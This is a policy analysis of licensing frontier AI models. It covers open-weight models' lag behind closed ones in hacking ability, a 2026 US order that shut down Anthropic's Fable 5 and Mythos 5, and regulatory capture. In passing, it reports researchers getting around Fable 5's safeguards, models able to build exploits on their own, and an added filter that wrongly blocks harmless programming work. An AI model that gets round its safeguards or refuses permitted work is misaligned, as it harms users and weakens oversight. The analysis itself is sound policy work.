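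*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in general ability. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out on November 4. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship models were about two to six months behind at release, including DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days. Epoch AI, which uses its own index, found an average lag of four months in early 2026.

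The lag in cybersecurity appears to be longer. In October, Barry estimated it at six to seven months in Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (March, 157) and GPT-5.5 (April, 162). Claude Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models had since reached 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, so the estimate could easily be off by a month or two.

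*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a somewhat shorter lag in the summer. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The lag through most of 2025 had been six to ten months. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests and models, so the difference between their figures doesn't show that the lag has grown since the summer.

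AISI cautioned that its results couldn't predict whether open-weight models would match the sudden jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview. By late September, a little over five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's restricted release, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had come close. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits on its own. Anthropic published the paper and has an interest in portraying a competitor's model as dangerous, but Epoch AI's scores are consistent with that conclusion.

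Open-weight models may also be cheaper to use. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with roughly $85 for the older closed models whose performance it matched. An attacker who waits some months for an open-weight model therefore doesn't necessarily pay more.

These figures measure the lag from a closed model's release, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A license to train could apply during that private period, while a license to release matters only once the developer is ready to publish. The figures are also weak evidence about biology. An open-weight model that is six months behind in hacking may not be six months behind in virus design, and AISI warns against extrapolating from its tests in this way.

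Waiting for approval uses up part of the lag. With a lag of six and a half months, a security firm that waits one month for a user license has five and a half months to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download a similar model. If the hacking lag shrank to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93 days, the firm would have about two months. A slower, more careful review would admit fewer attackers but leave approved defenders less time to use the model.

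A developer license could lengthen the lag by delaying the release of open-weight models, but only those from developers it covers. An American license would apply to Ergo. But when Amazon released Ergo's weights, those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a more capable model by Raschka's index, had been public for almost a month. Blocking Ergo would therefore have done little to limit the general ability available to the public. To lengthen the lag, the United States would also have to slow Chinese developers, by restricting their access to advanced chips and to the answers of American models, or persuade China to license them.

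## Whether companies or governments should approve users

As long as only closed models have a dangerous capability, someone has to decide who may use it. The company that runs the model can decide alone, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in their access programs. A government office can decide, as one does for people who handle anthrax. A third option combines developer and user licensing: the company decides, but under duties set by its own developer license. In June 2026 the US government abruptly took part of this decision away from Anthropic, and what followed is the best evidence so far of how the choice between these options works in practice.

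### Three ways to assign the decision

The best reason to let a company decide alone is that it knows its model and sees what each customer does with it. Anthropic's staff know which requests their filters block and which of those a malware analyst needs. If an approved firm starts behaving oddly, they can close its account the same day, while a government office would first have to hear about it from Anthropic. Applicants may also prefer to confide in a supplier they have chosen. A German power company might tell Anthropic where its control systems are weak but hesitate to tell the US government, which runs hacking operations.

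If companies approve users, a refused applicant can appeal only to the company that refused it. The company earns money from the customers it approves and takes the blame if one of them attacks somebody, so it could approve too many applicants or too few. Outsiders have too little information to tell which. The company is also unlikely to discover that an applicant with a genuine passport and business works for a foreign intelligence service.

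The best argument for having governments approve users is that they may know things about applicants that companies don't. An agency may have learned from an informant that a security firm is a front, and it can't share this with every AI company. A government approval could also be valid at all of them, so honest testers would apply only once, and someone refused access to Claude couldn't simply switch to OpenAI's models. The law also protects people more against officials than against companies. An American agency that refuses a license usually has to give reasons, and a court can overturn an arbitrary refusal, whereas a company can mostly choose its customers.

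Secrecy can undermine people's ability to challenge a government decision. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the government's process for challenging a place on the no-fly list was unconstitutional, because it didn't tell travelers whether they were on the list or why. A secret list of people barred from AI models would risk the same problem. Officials would also hold a register of who uses the most powerful hacking tools and for what, which would be a valuable target for foreign spies.

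Under a combined regime, the developer's license would require it to check users, and the government would supply only the information the company can't get itself. Gun sales in the United States work roughly like this. A dealer needs a federal license, and before most sales must check the buyer's identification and send the details to the FBI or a state agency, which tells the dealer to proceed, deny the sale or wait. The dealer doesn't learn the reason for a denial, but the buyer can ask for it and appeal. The FBI must destroy the identifying details of approved buyers within 24 hours.

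Anthropic would still examine certificates and sample reports from Larch Street Security, the invented nine-person firm. It would also send the names of the owners and testers to a government office, which would answer yes, no or wait. Anthropic would then decide and, if the firm was refused, tell it whether the refusal came from Anthropic or the office. The firm could appeal a refusal by Anthropic to an outside reviewer, and a refusal by the office to a judge cleared to see the evidence. The license could also require figures on refusals and misuse, and let regulators run undercover tests.

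Under this arrangement, a company will refuse too many people if it faces penalties for approving attackers but none for refusing defenders. Banks have done this under anti-money-laundering rules, closing the accounts of whole groups, such as small money-transfer firms, because their business wasn't worth the risk or the effort of checking each one. A regulator would have to count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful approvals. If the government office often answered "no" and never explained why, the government would in effect be deciding who gets approved, and the companies' involvement would only add paperwork.

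### The order of June 2

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April started an argument in Washington over whether officials should see such models before customers did. President Trump answered with Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

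1. A developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model." The head of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified process for measuring hacking ability.
2. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The third part resembles a voluntary combined regime for early users, since neither companies nor the government picks them alone. The order also states that its section on model releases does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

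The weakness of a voluntary scheme is that developers can decline to join, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to members of Project Glasswing. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026).

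Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, but not permanent residents. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. So Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

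Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes a fuller account by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly turned to export controls.

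Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed nearly all of this. The company objected that officials had presented their evidence only verbally, and that other public models already had the abilities that worried officials. It argued that no company could release a new frontier model if the government held everyone to the same standard. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. In R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, a security researcher who had reviewed the findings calls the order a self-inflicted setback for national defense.

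Outsiders can't settle the dispute because the government never published its evidence, and Anthropic had too much money at stake for its account to be enough. Anthropic says that testers at the Commerce Department's own AI center later agreed that both its original and revised safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If that is true, the case for shutting down the public version was weak.

Some people suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the new order. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But the administration soon held back a competitor as well. On June 26 OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to selected, government-approved partners, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). OpenAI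 described this more mildly, writing that it had told the government about the partners' participation. It added that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared the models for a broad launch on July 8.

Also on June 26, Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The approved organizations were American, so Glasswing's foreign members had to wait. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. Officials went from a total ban to a list of approved users in two weeks, which is fast for a government.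 But they published no criteria for the list, and a hospital network left off it had no office to apply to.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them before others find them
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
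- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised government testers computing power for their research and earlier access to its most capable models. It added a filter to Fable 5 that, by its own account, blocks harmless programming work more often, so the settlement also inconvenienced ordinary users.

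The second and third commitments resemble conditions on a developer license, although Anthropic agreed to them only after it had released the models.

### Whether a prompt is an export

Lutnick's order depended on treating the use of a model as an export. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. For example, an engineer in Ohio may need a license to show a visiting foreign researcher the plans for a controlled machine.

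The dispute is over whether answering a prompt "releases" the model in this sense. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably doesn't, because the user sees only the answer and never the weights, the design or the source code. The Commerce Department had taken a similar view of remote software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. It did not count remote use of a program as an export when the user didn't receive the technology or source code, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

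The government could reply that a model's answers reveal more than an ordinary program's output does, since a foreign company can use them for distillation. But *Harvard Law Review* notes that engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules still don't treat sharing that program with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, describes a theory that would suit the government better. The export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some items for carrying out cyberattacks. An answer containing a working exploit might therefore itself be an export, while one containing a recipe would not be. Requiring a license for such answers would come close to licensing users for a dangerous capability. But Commerce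 would have to name the outputs and the controlled items they help people develop or use, whereas Lutnick restricted whole models.

The law is clearest on model weights. If they are controlled technology, giving a foreign employee access to them is probably a deemed export. Treating access this way would affect very few users, and Rozenshtein warns that it could exclude some of the researchers who would have to repair the safeguards.

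Lutnick based the order partly on a rule about military intelligence users in a set group of countries, but the order required a license for foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown found no precedent for that. Lutnick also relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology, which an export control expert told Reuters the department had never used.

The procedure gave little protection against a mistake. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a license, without public notice or comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that such a letter doesn't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). Those departments do review license applications, so a request to serve a single Canadian customer could have received more scrutiny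 inside the government than the order that cut off customers around the world.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government over the order. It had built its product on Anthropic's models, and its development team included Canadians working in Canada. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company filed its complaint in Washington on June 23 and called the harm to its business "existential." The company argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under export law and that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5 (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026).

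Legion dropped the suit after access returned, as its law firm confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The court therefore never ruled on whether remote use is an export. The government could send another company the same kind of letter, and a short ban might again end before a judge could rule on it.

### A rule about users that bound the developer

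Lutnick's order sorted people by nationality, which is a poor guide to their intentions. It excluded Legion's Canadian programmers along with more than 95% of humanity, but would have let an American extortionist log in. Only Anthropic could apply for the license, not the people excluded, so the order legally restricted the developer even though it described which users to keep out.

Anthropic would have had to check a vast number of identities to obey the requirement without shutting everyone out. The company said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. If an automated passport check worked for 99% of 200 million users, staff would still have to handle the other two million by hand.

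Even that would have covered only the people Anthropic deals with directly. Many businesses build its models into their own software, and Anthropic can't see which of their employees is typing a question. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised such businesses to find out which foreign employees and contractors could reach the models, including through automated systems that pass requests along. A rule about foreigners' access to Claude could therefore require, for example, a sales department in Texas to record its employees' nationalities.

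The problem would have been much smaller with Mythos 5 alone, because Anthropic had already vetted Glasswing's 200 or so members and could have asked each one to keep certain employees from using the model. A government that wants to regulate users therefore has to give hosts time to identify them first. Regulating users is also easier if the rules cover only the capability the government is worried about.

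Officials could reply that they had no such option with Fable 5, because they no longer trusted the safeguards that were supposed to keep its hacking abilities out of the public's reach. The hardest problem for any user license is that it only works if safeguards keep everyone else from using the dangerous capability. Once regulators doubt the safeguards, every customer is a potential user of that capability, and regulators have to decide whether the developer may offer the model at all. A law that licensed users would therefore still need some rule about developers' safeguards, including how much evidence of a flaw justifies a shutdown.

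### The unpublished framework

In early August, agencies reportedly finished the framework that Trump's June order called for, but the administration was still keeping it secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The order outlines a classified process, an NSA designation and jointly chosen partners, but a developer can't tell from that whether its next model qualifies.

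Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this de facto licensing in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He writes that the government's steps together amount to a license, though no single step created one. The government shut down Anthropic's models, a second company then delayed its release at the government's request, and officials later cleared that release. Conner accepts that the shutdown may have been legitimate, but he worries that secrecy could let officials, for example, give one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other's.

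The order rules out mandatory licensing, which contradicts Conner, but the administration's own statements support him. Sacks said Anthropic declined a request and then received an order. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. Still, two cases in one month are a small sample, and nobody outside the government knows how it would treat a developer that politely declined to take part.

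Conner wants Congress to hold hearings and write a law. Under that law, the executive branch could restrict a model temporarily, but it would have to disclose the restriction and defend it in court, and Congress might be able to override it. He regards the FRONTIER Act as an early attempt at such a law. If Anthropic's account of the evidence is right, the June order would almost certainly have failed the bill's test for catastrophic risk. The bill would also have let officials restrict particular users instead of the whole model.

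Anthropic agrees with much of this. It supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, with a transparent process based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such a power in an essay days before the letter arrived.

Dean Ball, who worked in Trump's White House science office, argues in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the June order created an involuntary approval regime whose requirements nobody knows. In his view, even the administration couldn't say what would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. The settlement with Anthropic didn't clarify the requirements. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the two sides reached it through private letters and published no standard for what had triggered the controls or what had satisfied the government.

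Ball's own design, which he proposed before the June events, would have private bodies, not officials, write safety standards for AI developers. *Liability for misuse of models* describes how it would work. A legislature would set up a commission to license these bodies, which would compete to certify developers. In return, certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models. Ball based the design on a London stock market for smaller companies, where each company must hire an approved adviser. The adviser confirms that the company meets the rules, monitors it, and reports breaches to the exchange.

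A private body of this kind could also help approve users. It could publish what a developer must check before giving a penetration tester access, and hear appeals from firms the developer refuses. That would give Larch Street written criteria and somebody other than Anthropic to appeal to. But developers would choose the body that judges them, so the bodies might compete by being lenient. The commission would have to withdraw licenses from those that did. A private body also couldn't search intelligence files, so a government office would still have to check whether an applicant was a front for a foreign intelligence service.

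## Regulatory capture and competition

A license is worth more to a company when its rivals can't get one, so whoever licenses AI, whether a government office, a private certifier or an AI company, will face pressure from the firms it assesses. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues use the term only when a policy both harms the public interest and results from industry influence.

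### Why an industry might want a license

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler made the classic argument that firms often seek regulation because a government can legally keep competitors out of a market and firms can't. At the time, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between American states, had not admitted a new major carrier in more than 30 years.

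Firms tend to win contests over regulation because each has a lot at stake. Suppose a licensing rule protects five AI developers from new competitors. Each developer earns an extra $200 million a year, and 100 million customers each pay $10 more. A developer could spend $50 million on lobbying and still gain $150 million in the first year. Hardly any customer would write a letter to save $10, and most would never learn they were paying it. Stigler took this point about small and large groups from the economist Mancur Olson (ProMarket, 2021).

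Stigler also wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry." Another essay in ProMarket calls this an overstatement. One counterexample is that Congress opened airline routes to new carriers in 1978 although most of the big airlines objected.

The economist Sam Peltzman holds a milder view that fits AI better. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes his argument that a rule can improve health or safety and still protect large firms from competition. For example, an established drugmaker can afford the trials for a new drug more easily than a small one. The bank rules Congress passed in 2010 made banks safer, but the cost of complying led many smaller banks to leave the business.

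A licensing rule can attract both idealists and profiteers. The economist Bruce Yandle called them Baptists and bootleggers, after two groups that gain when a town bans liquor sales. The R Street Institute points out that such alliances need not be cynical, because people in an industry can share the advocates' concerns. When Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, he could have been worried about AI and also expected OpenAI to do well under the rules.

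### Lobbying, expertise and jobs

Lobbying is the most visible way for companies to influence a regulator. Industry employed 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite.

Companies' influence through expertise is harder to limit because regulators need that expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognize their own ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the advice they give. Independent experts would help, but regulators struggle to hire specialists because companies pay more, according to a policy brief from Mila, a Canadian AI institute. Under a developer license, officials would often judge a model that only its developer had studied closely.

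Companies can also hire the people who write the rules. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was known as a critic of the technology industry before he joined the French AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the European Union's AI Act that would have covered the company. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had fought cybercrime to a hearing, where they mixed useful information with points that suited their employer. Banning officials from taking such jobs would remove that bias but could also make it harder for government to recruit experts.

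Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts in early 2024 and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions officials consider, as an important way that companies influence policy. Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most also thought that industry had not yet captured US policy on general-purpose AI. These are informed opinions from before the first state frontier laws, so they are better evidence of how companies influence policy than of how much influence they have now.

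In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common categories were shaping public debate and evading or reinterpreting existing law, and companies often justified their positions by arguing that regulation stifles innovation. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that the count doesn't measure how much capture occurs. It probably also misses methods that reporters don't hear about, such as private meetings.

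In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested one version of the expertise theory, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material. They extracted the citations from 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. University comments cited research articles at about eight times the rate of business comments.

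That is good evidence that companies don't dominate this channel with research. It is much weaker evidence that they lack influence, because a company can make its case in a meeting and can describe its own unreleased model without a citation. Businesses also get help from trade associations, which usually represent industry and cited legal sources at about three times the rate of individual businesses.

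Professions, as well as companies, could capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that lawyers, health care providers and other professions might use a central regulator to hold back technology that threatens their income. A license limited to dangerous capabilities would give them less opportunity to do this than a license for all advanced AI.

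### The same cost for two developers

A developer license favors large companies if much of its cost is fixed. Suppose testing, security audits and lawyers cost every licensed developer $20 million a year, whatever its size. The figures below are invented, and both companies start with a profit of 10%.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | $100 million |
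| Profit without a license requirement | $2 billion | $10 million |
| Cost of the license | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 20% |
| Result with the license | $1.98 billion profit | $10 million loss |

The large developer could recover the cost by raising its prices 0.1%, but the small one would have to raise them 20% without losing any customers, which it probably couldn't do.

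Waiting for approval would also hurt a small company more than a large one, which can keep selling last year's model while officials review the new one. A start-up with a single product earns nothing during the review but still has to pay its staff. An unusual design could make the wait longer, as in nuclear licensing.

At today's frontier, though, a license would not be the main obstacle to a new competitor, because investors who can pay for the chips can also pay for the legal work. A training run that just reaches the 10^26-operation threshold in the American bills costs about $140 million at the rental prices assumed earlier, so a $20 million license would add 14% to the cost. It would add 2% to the cost of a billion-dollar run.

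That could change if the regulator lowers its threshold as training gets more efficient. If the computing needed for a given ability fell tenfold in a year, the $140 million training run would cost $14 million, and a $20 million license would cost more than the training. A regulator that lowers its threshold to cover smaller developers who can build a dangerous capability will therefore exclude more of them, unless it also makes compliance cheaper.

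Large companies can also shape what the license requires. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to adopt their existing practices, because they would have little to change while their competitors had to catch up. State AI laws are consistent with this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the strictest proposals failed and modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it wrote that the law would formalize what it and many other frontier developers already did. But SB 53 spares smaller companies, so it is weak evidence of an attempt to keep them out.

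An older case shows how a company can control a standard. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, a private body whose electrical code many American states adopt as law, considered a proposal to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring. The country's largest maker of steel pipe and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel company could be liable under antitrust law. Companies that lobby the government itself are mostly protected from antitrust liability, so an AI developer that pressed Congress for an unfair licensing law would be much safer from such liability than one that packed a private standards meeting.

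### Anthropic's draft bill

Companies can also gain from a regulator with very little power. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that critics called the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Both proposals set the same thresholds of deaths, injuries and damage for stopping a model, but they differ in who would have to go to court. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order, which the company could challenge afterwards. Anthropic's draft would make the Commerce Department persuade a federal judge before anything happened:

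1. An independent evaluator that finds an imminent risk reports it to the department within 72 hours.
2. The department prepares its own case and petitions the court.
3. The judge decides every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator.
4. The judge also considers the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticizes the draft for not telling the judge to weigh the harm from leaving the model available (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The model would presumably stay on the market during the case unless the judge ordered otherwise.

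The evaluators would be weaker too, because they would only register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act's evaluators would be licensed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the developer could pay them as long as the payment was "not contingent on the evaluations' results." That condition rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but a developer could still switch evaluators after an unfavorable one. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

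Hashim adds that the department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could tighten the rules. But Hashim thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and AI systems that automate AI research.

Anthropic had a good reason to want a judge involved, since a letter from the Commerce Secretary had forced it to take two models offline in June. But a company that feared arbitrary officials and one that wanted weak oversight might write much the same bill, so Anthropic's motive can't be determined from the text. The company told Politico that the draft reflected proposals it had promoted to lawmakers since June. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise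 enough" and promised to revise it.

Congress hasn't passed the draft, so it isn't regulatory capture, but it is evidence against the assumption that leading developers always want strict licensing to keep out competitors. Anthropic has supported AI regulation more openly than most of its rivals, yet its draft would have made it hard to block a model. OpenAI's earlier opposition to SB 53 is further evidence against that assumption. Some experts told Wei and colleagues in 2024 that they feared weak rules, which seem to be the more immediate danger.

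### When a supplier approves its rivals

User licenses affect competition among security firms because an AI company decides which of them can use its strongest hacking model. Anthropic may also compete with some of the firms it judges, since its code-scanning tool resembles products they sell. A firm must give Anthropic details about its service to clients, which help Anthropic prevent misuse but could also help a competitor. Anthropic can later withdraw the firm's access at its sole discretion.

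There is no publicly known, proven case of an AI company refusing a security firm because the firm was a rival. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a refused firm that hopes to reapply has reason to keep quiet. A dispute over ordinary coding software shows that AI companies can be tempted to restrict rivals' access. In June 2025, Anthropic sharply cut the direct access to Claude that it sold to Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, while OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the company. Windsurf complained that it had received less than a week's notice. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI.

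The effect on small security firms is mixed. A large competitor could spread the costs of approval over many more clients than Larch Street Security, the hypothetical nine-person company. But under the 75-user limit, Larch Street could give its whole testing team Red Team Access, while a company with 500 testers could give it to only 15% of them.

American antitrust law would give little help to a firm that was refused access. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court emphasized that even a monopolist can usually choose whom to deal with. A narrow exception comes from *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985), in which a dominant ski company ended a profitable joint ticket with a smaller rival and refused to sell it lift tickets even at full price. A security firm that lost its access might cite that case, but it would first have to show that the AI company had monopoly power. That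 would be difficult while OpenAI offers a similar program and open-weight models trail by six or seven months.

The legal risk grows if AI companies act together. A shared list of refused applicants would stop an attacker from trying one company after another, but it could also shut an honest firm out of the whole market. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member store isn't automatically illegal unless the cooperative has market power or controls something that competitors need. AI companies sharing a list that covers every leading model might meet that condition. Congress could authorize shared lists and require a way to correct mistakes.

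### Evidence from licensed occupations

Economists have studied licensing most closely in ordinary occupations. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) compares occupations that some states license and others don't. Licensing raised wages and hours per worker but reduced the number of people employed. The paper estimates that licensing destroyed 12% of the value that workers and consumers would otherwise have gained from the occupation, with workers bearing 70% of the loss and consumers 30%.

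When licensing raised the price of a service by $10, consumers valued it about $8 more, so they lost about $2. For every $10 that the required training cost workers, they recovered only $6 in higher wages.

Kleiner is harsher in a passage quoted by the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, where he writes that licensing has imposed net costs on society with little improvement in quality, health or safety. This and the $8 figure can both be true if a license makes customers more confident without making the work much better.

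The mechanism should partly apply to user licenses. If fewer penetration testers can use the best models, those who can will probably charge more, and a small hospital may go without a test. *The AI Driver's Licence* proposes the closest match, a license that would require large numbers of ordinary workers to take a course, as many occupational licenses do.

The 12% estimate doesn't apply to AI licensing because it leaves out most of the benefit an AI license is meant to provide. A plumber's license mainly protects the plumber's customers, whose willingness to pay reflects how much they value it. A license to use a model's hacking abilities protects strangers who never buy anything from the user, so the benefit of preventing an attack would not show up in wages or prices. The Minneapolis Fed also notes that the study provides little evidence about occupations that every state licenses, such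 as medicine. Virus design has more in common with medicine than with most trades that only some states license.

Occupational licensing also shows that competitors who control a licensing body can use it to exclude rivals. Practicing dentists held most of the seats on North Carolina's dental board. After dentists complained that non-dentists were whitening teeth cheaply, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering them to stop. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the board had no immunity from antitrust law because the state did not actively supervise it. A private AI standards body run by developers could face the same problem.

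### Remedies for strict rules and weak ones

Licensing can benefit large companies if the requirements are too strict for their competitors to meet or too weak to protect the public. Some remedies for one of these problems worsen the other.

Published criteria give a security firm a standard to cite if a company refuses it without good reason, and a watchdog a standard to cite if a regulator approves a careless developer. The regulator may have to keep a few details secret, such as how it detects false identities. Published criteria don't help if large companies write them, so the regulator should also publish who proposed each requirement. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, which summarizes the study by Birhane and colleagues, cites calls in other industries for binding rules on contacts between government and companies.

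Appeals mainly protect applicants. A refused developer or security firm has a strong reason to appeal, but people endangered by a bad approval usually don't know they are at risk. A regulator that has to defend every refusal but no approvals will come to favor approval. One way to correct this is to let an outside group challenge approvals and have a separate office recheck a random sample of them.

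Independent evaluators work only if they can report bad news without losing business. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in an experiment, published in 2013, with 473 polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

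An AI regulator could copy this by collecting fees from developers and assigning the evaluators itself. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would instead let developers pay the evaluators who judge them. Measuring smoke is easier than measuring whether a model can help with a biological weapon, so the improvement might be smaller. Evaluators are also in short supply. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that neither the necessary testing methods nor a supply of certified assessors existed yet. It argued that if Congress overrode state laws before they existed, there could be a period with no working rules.

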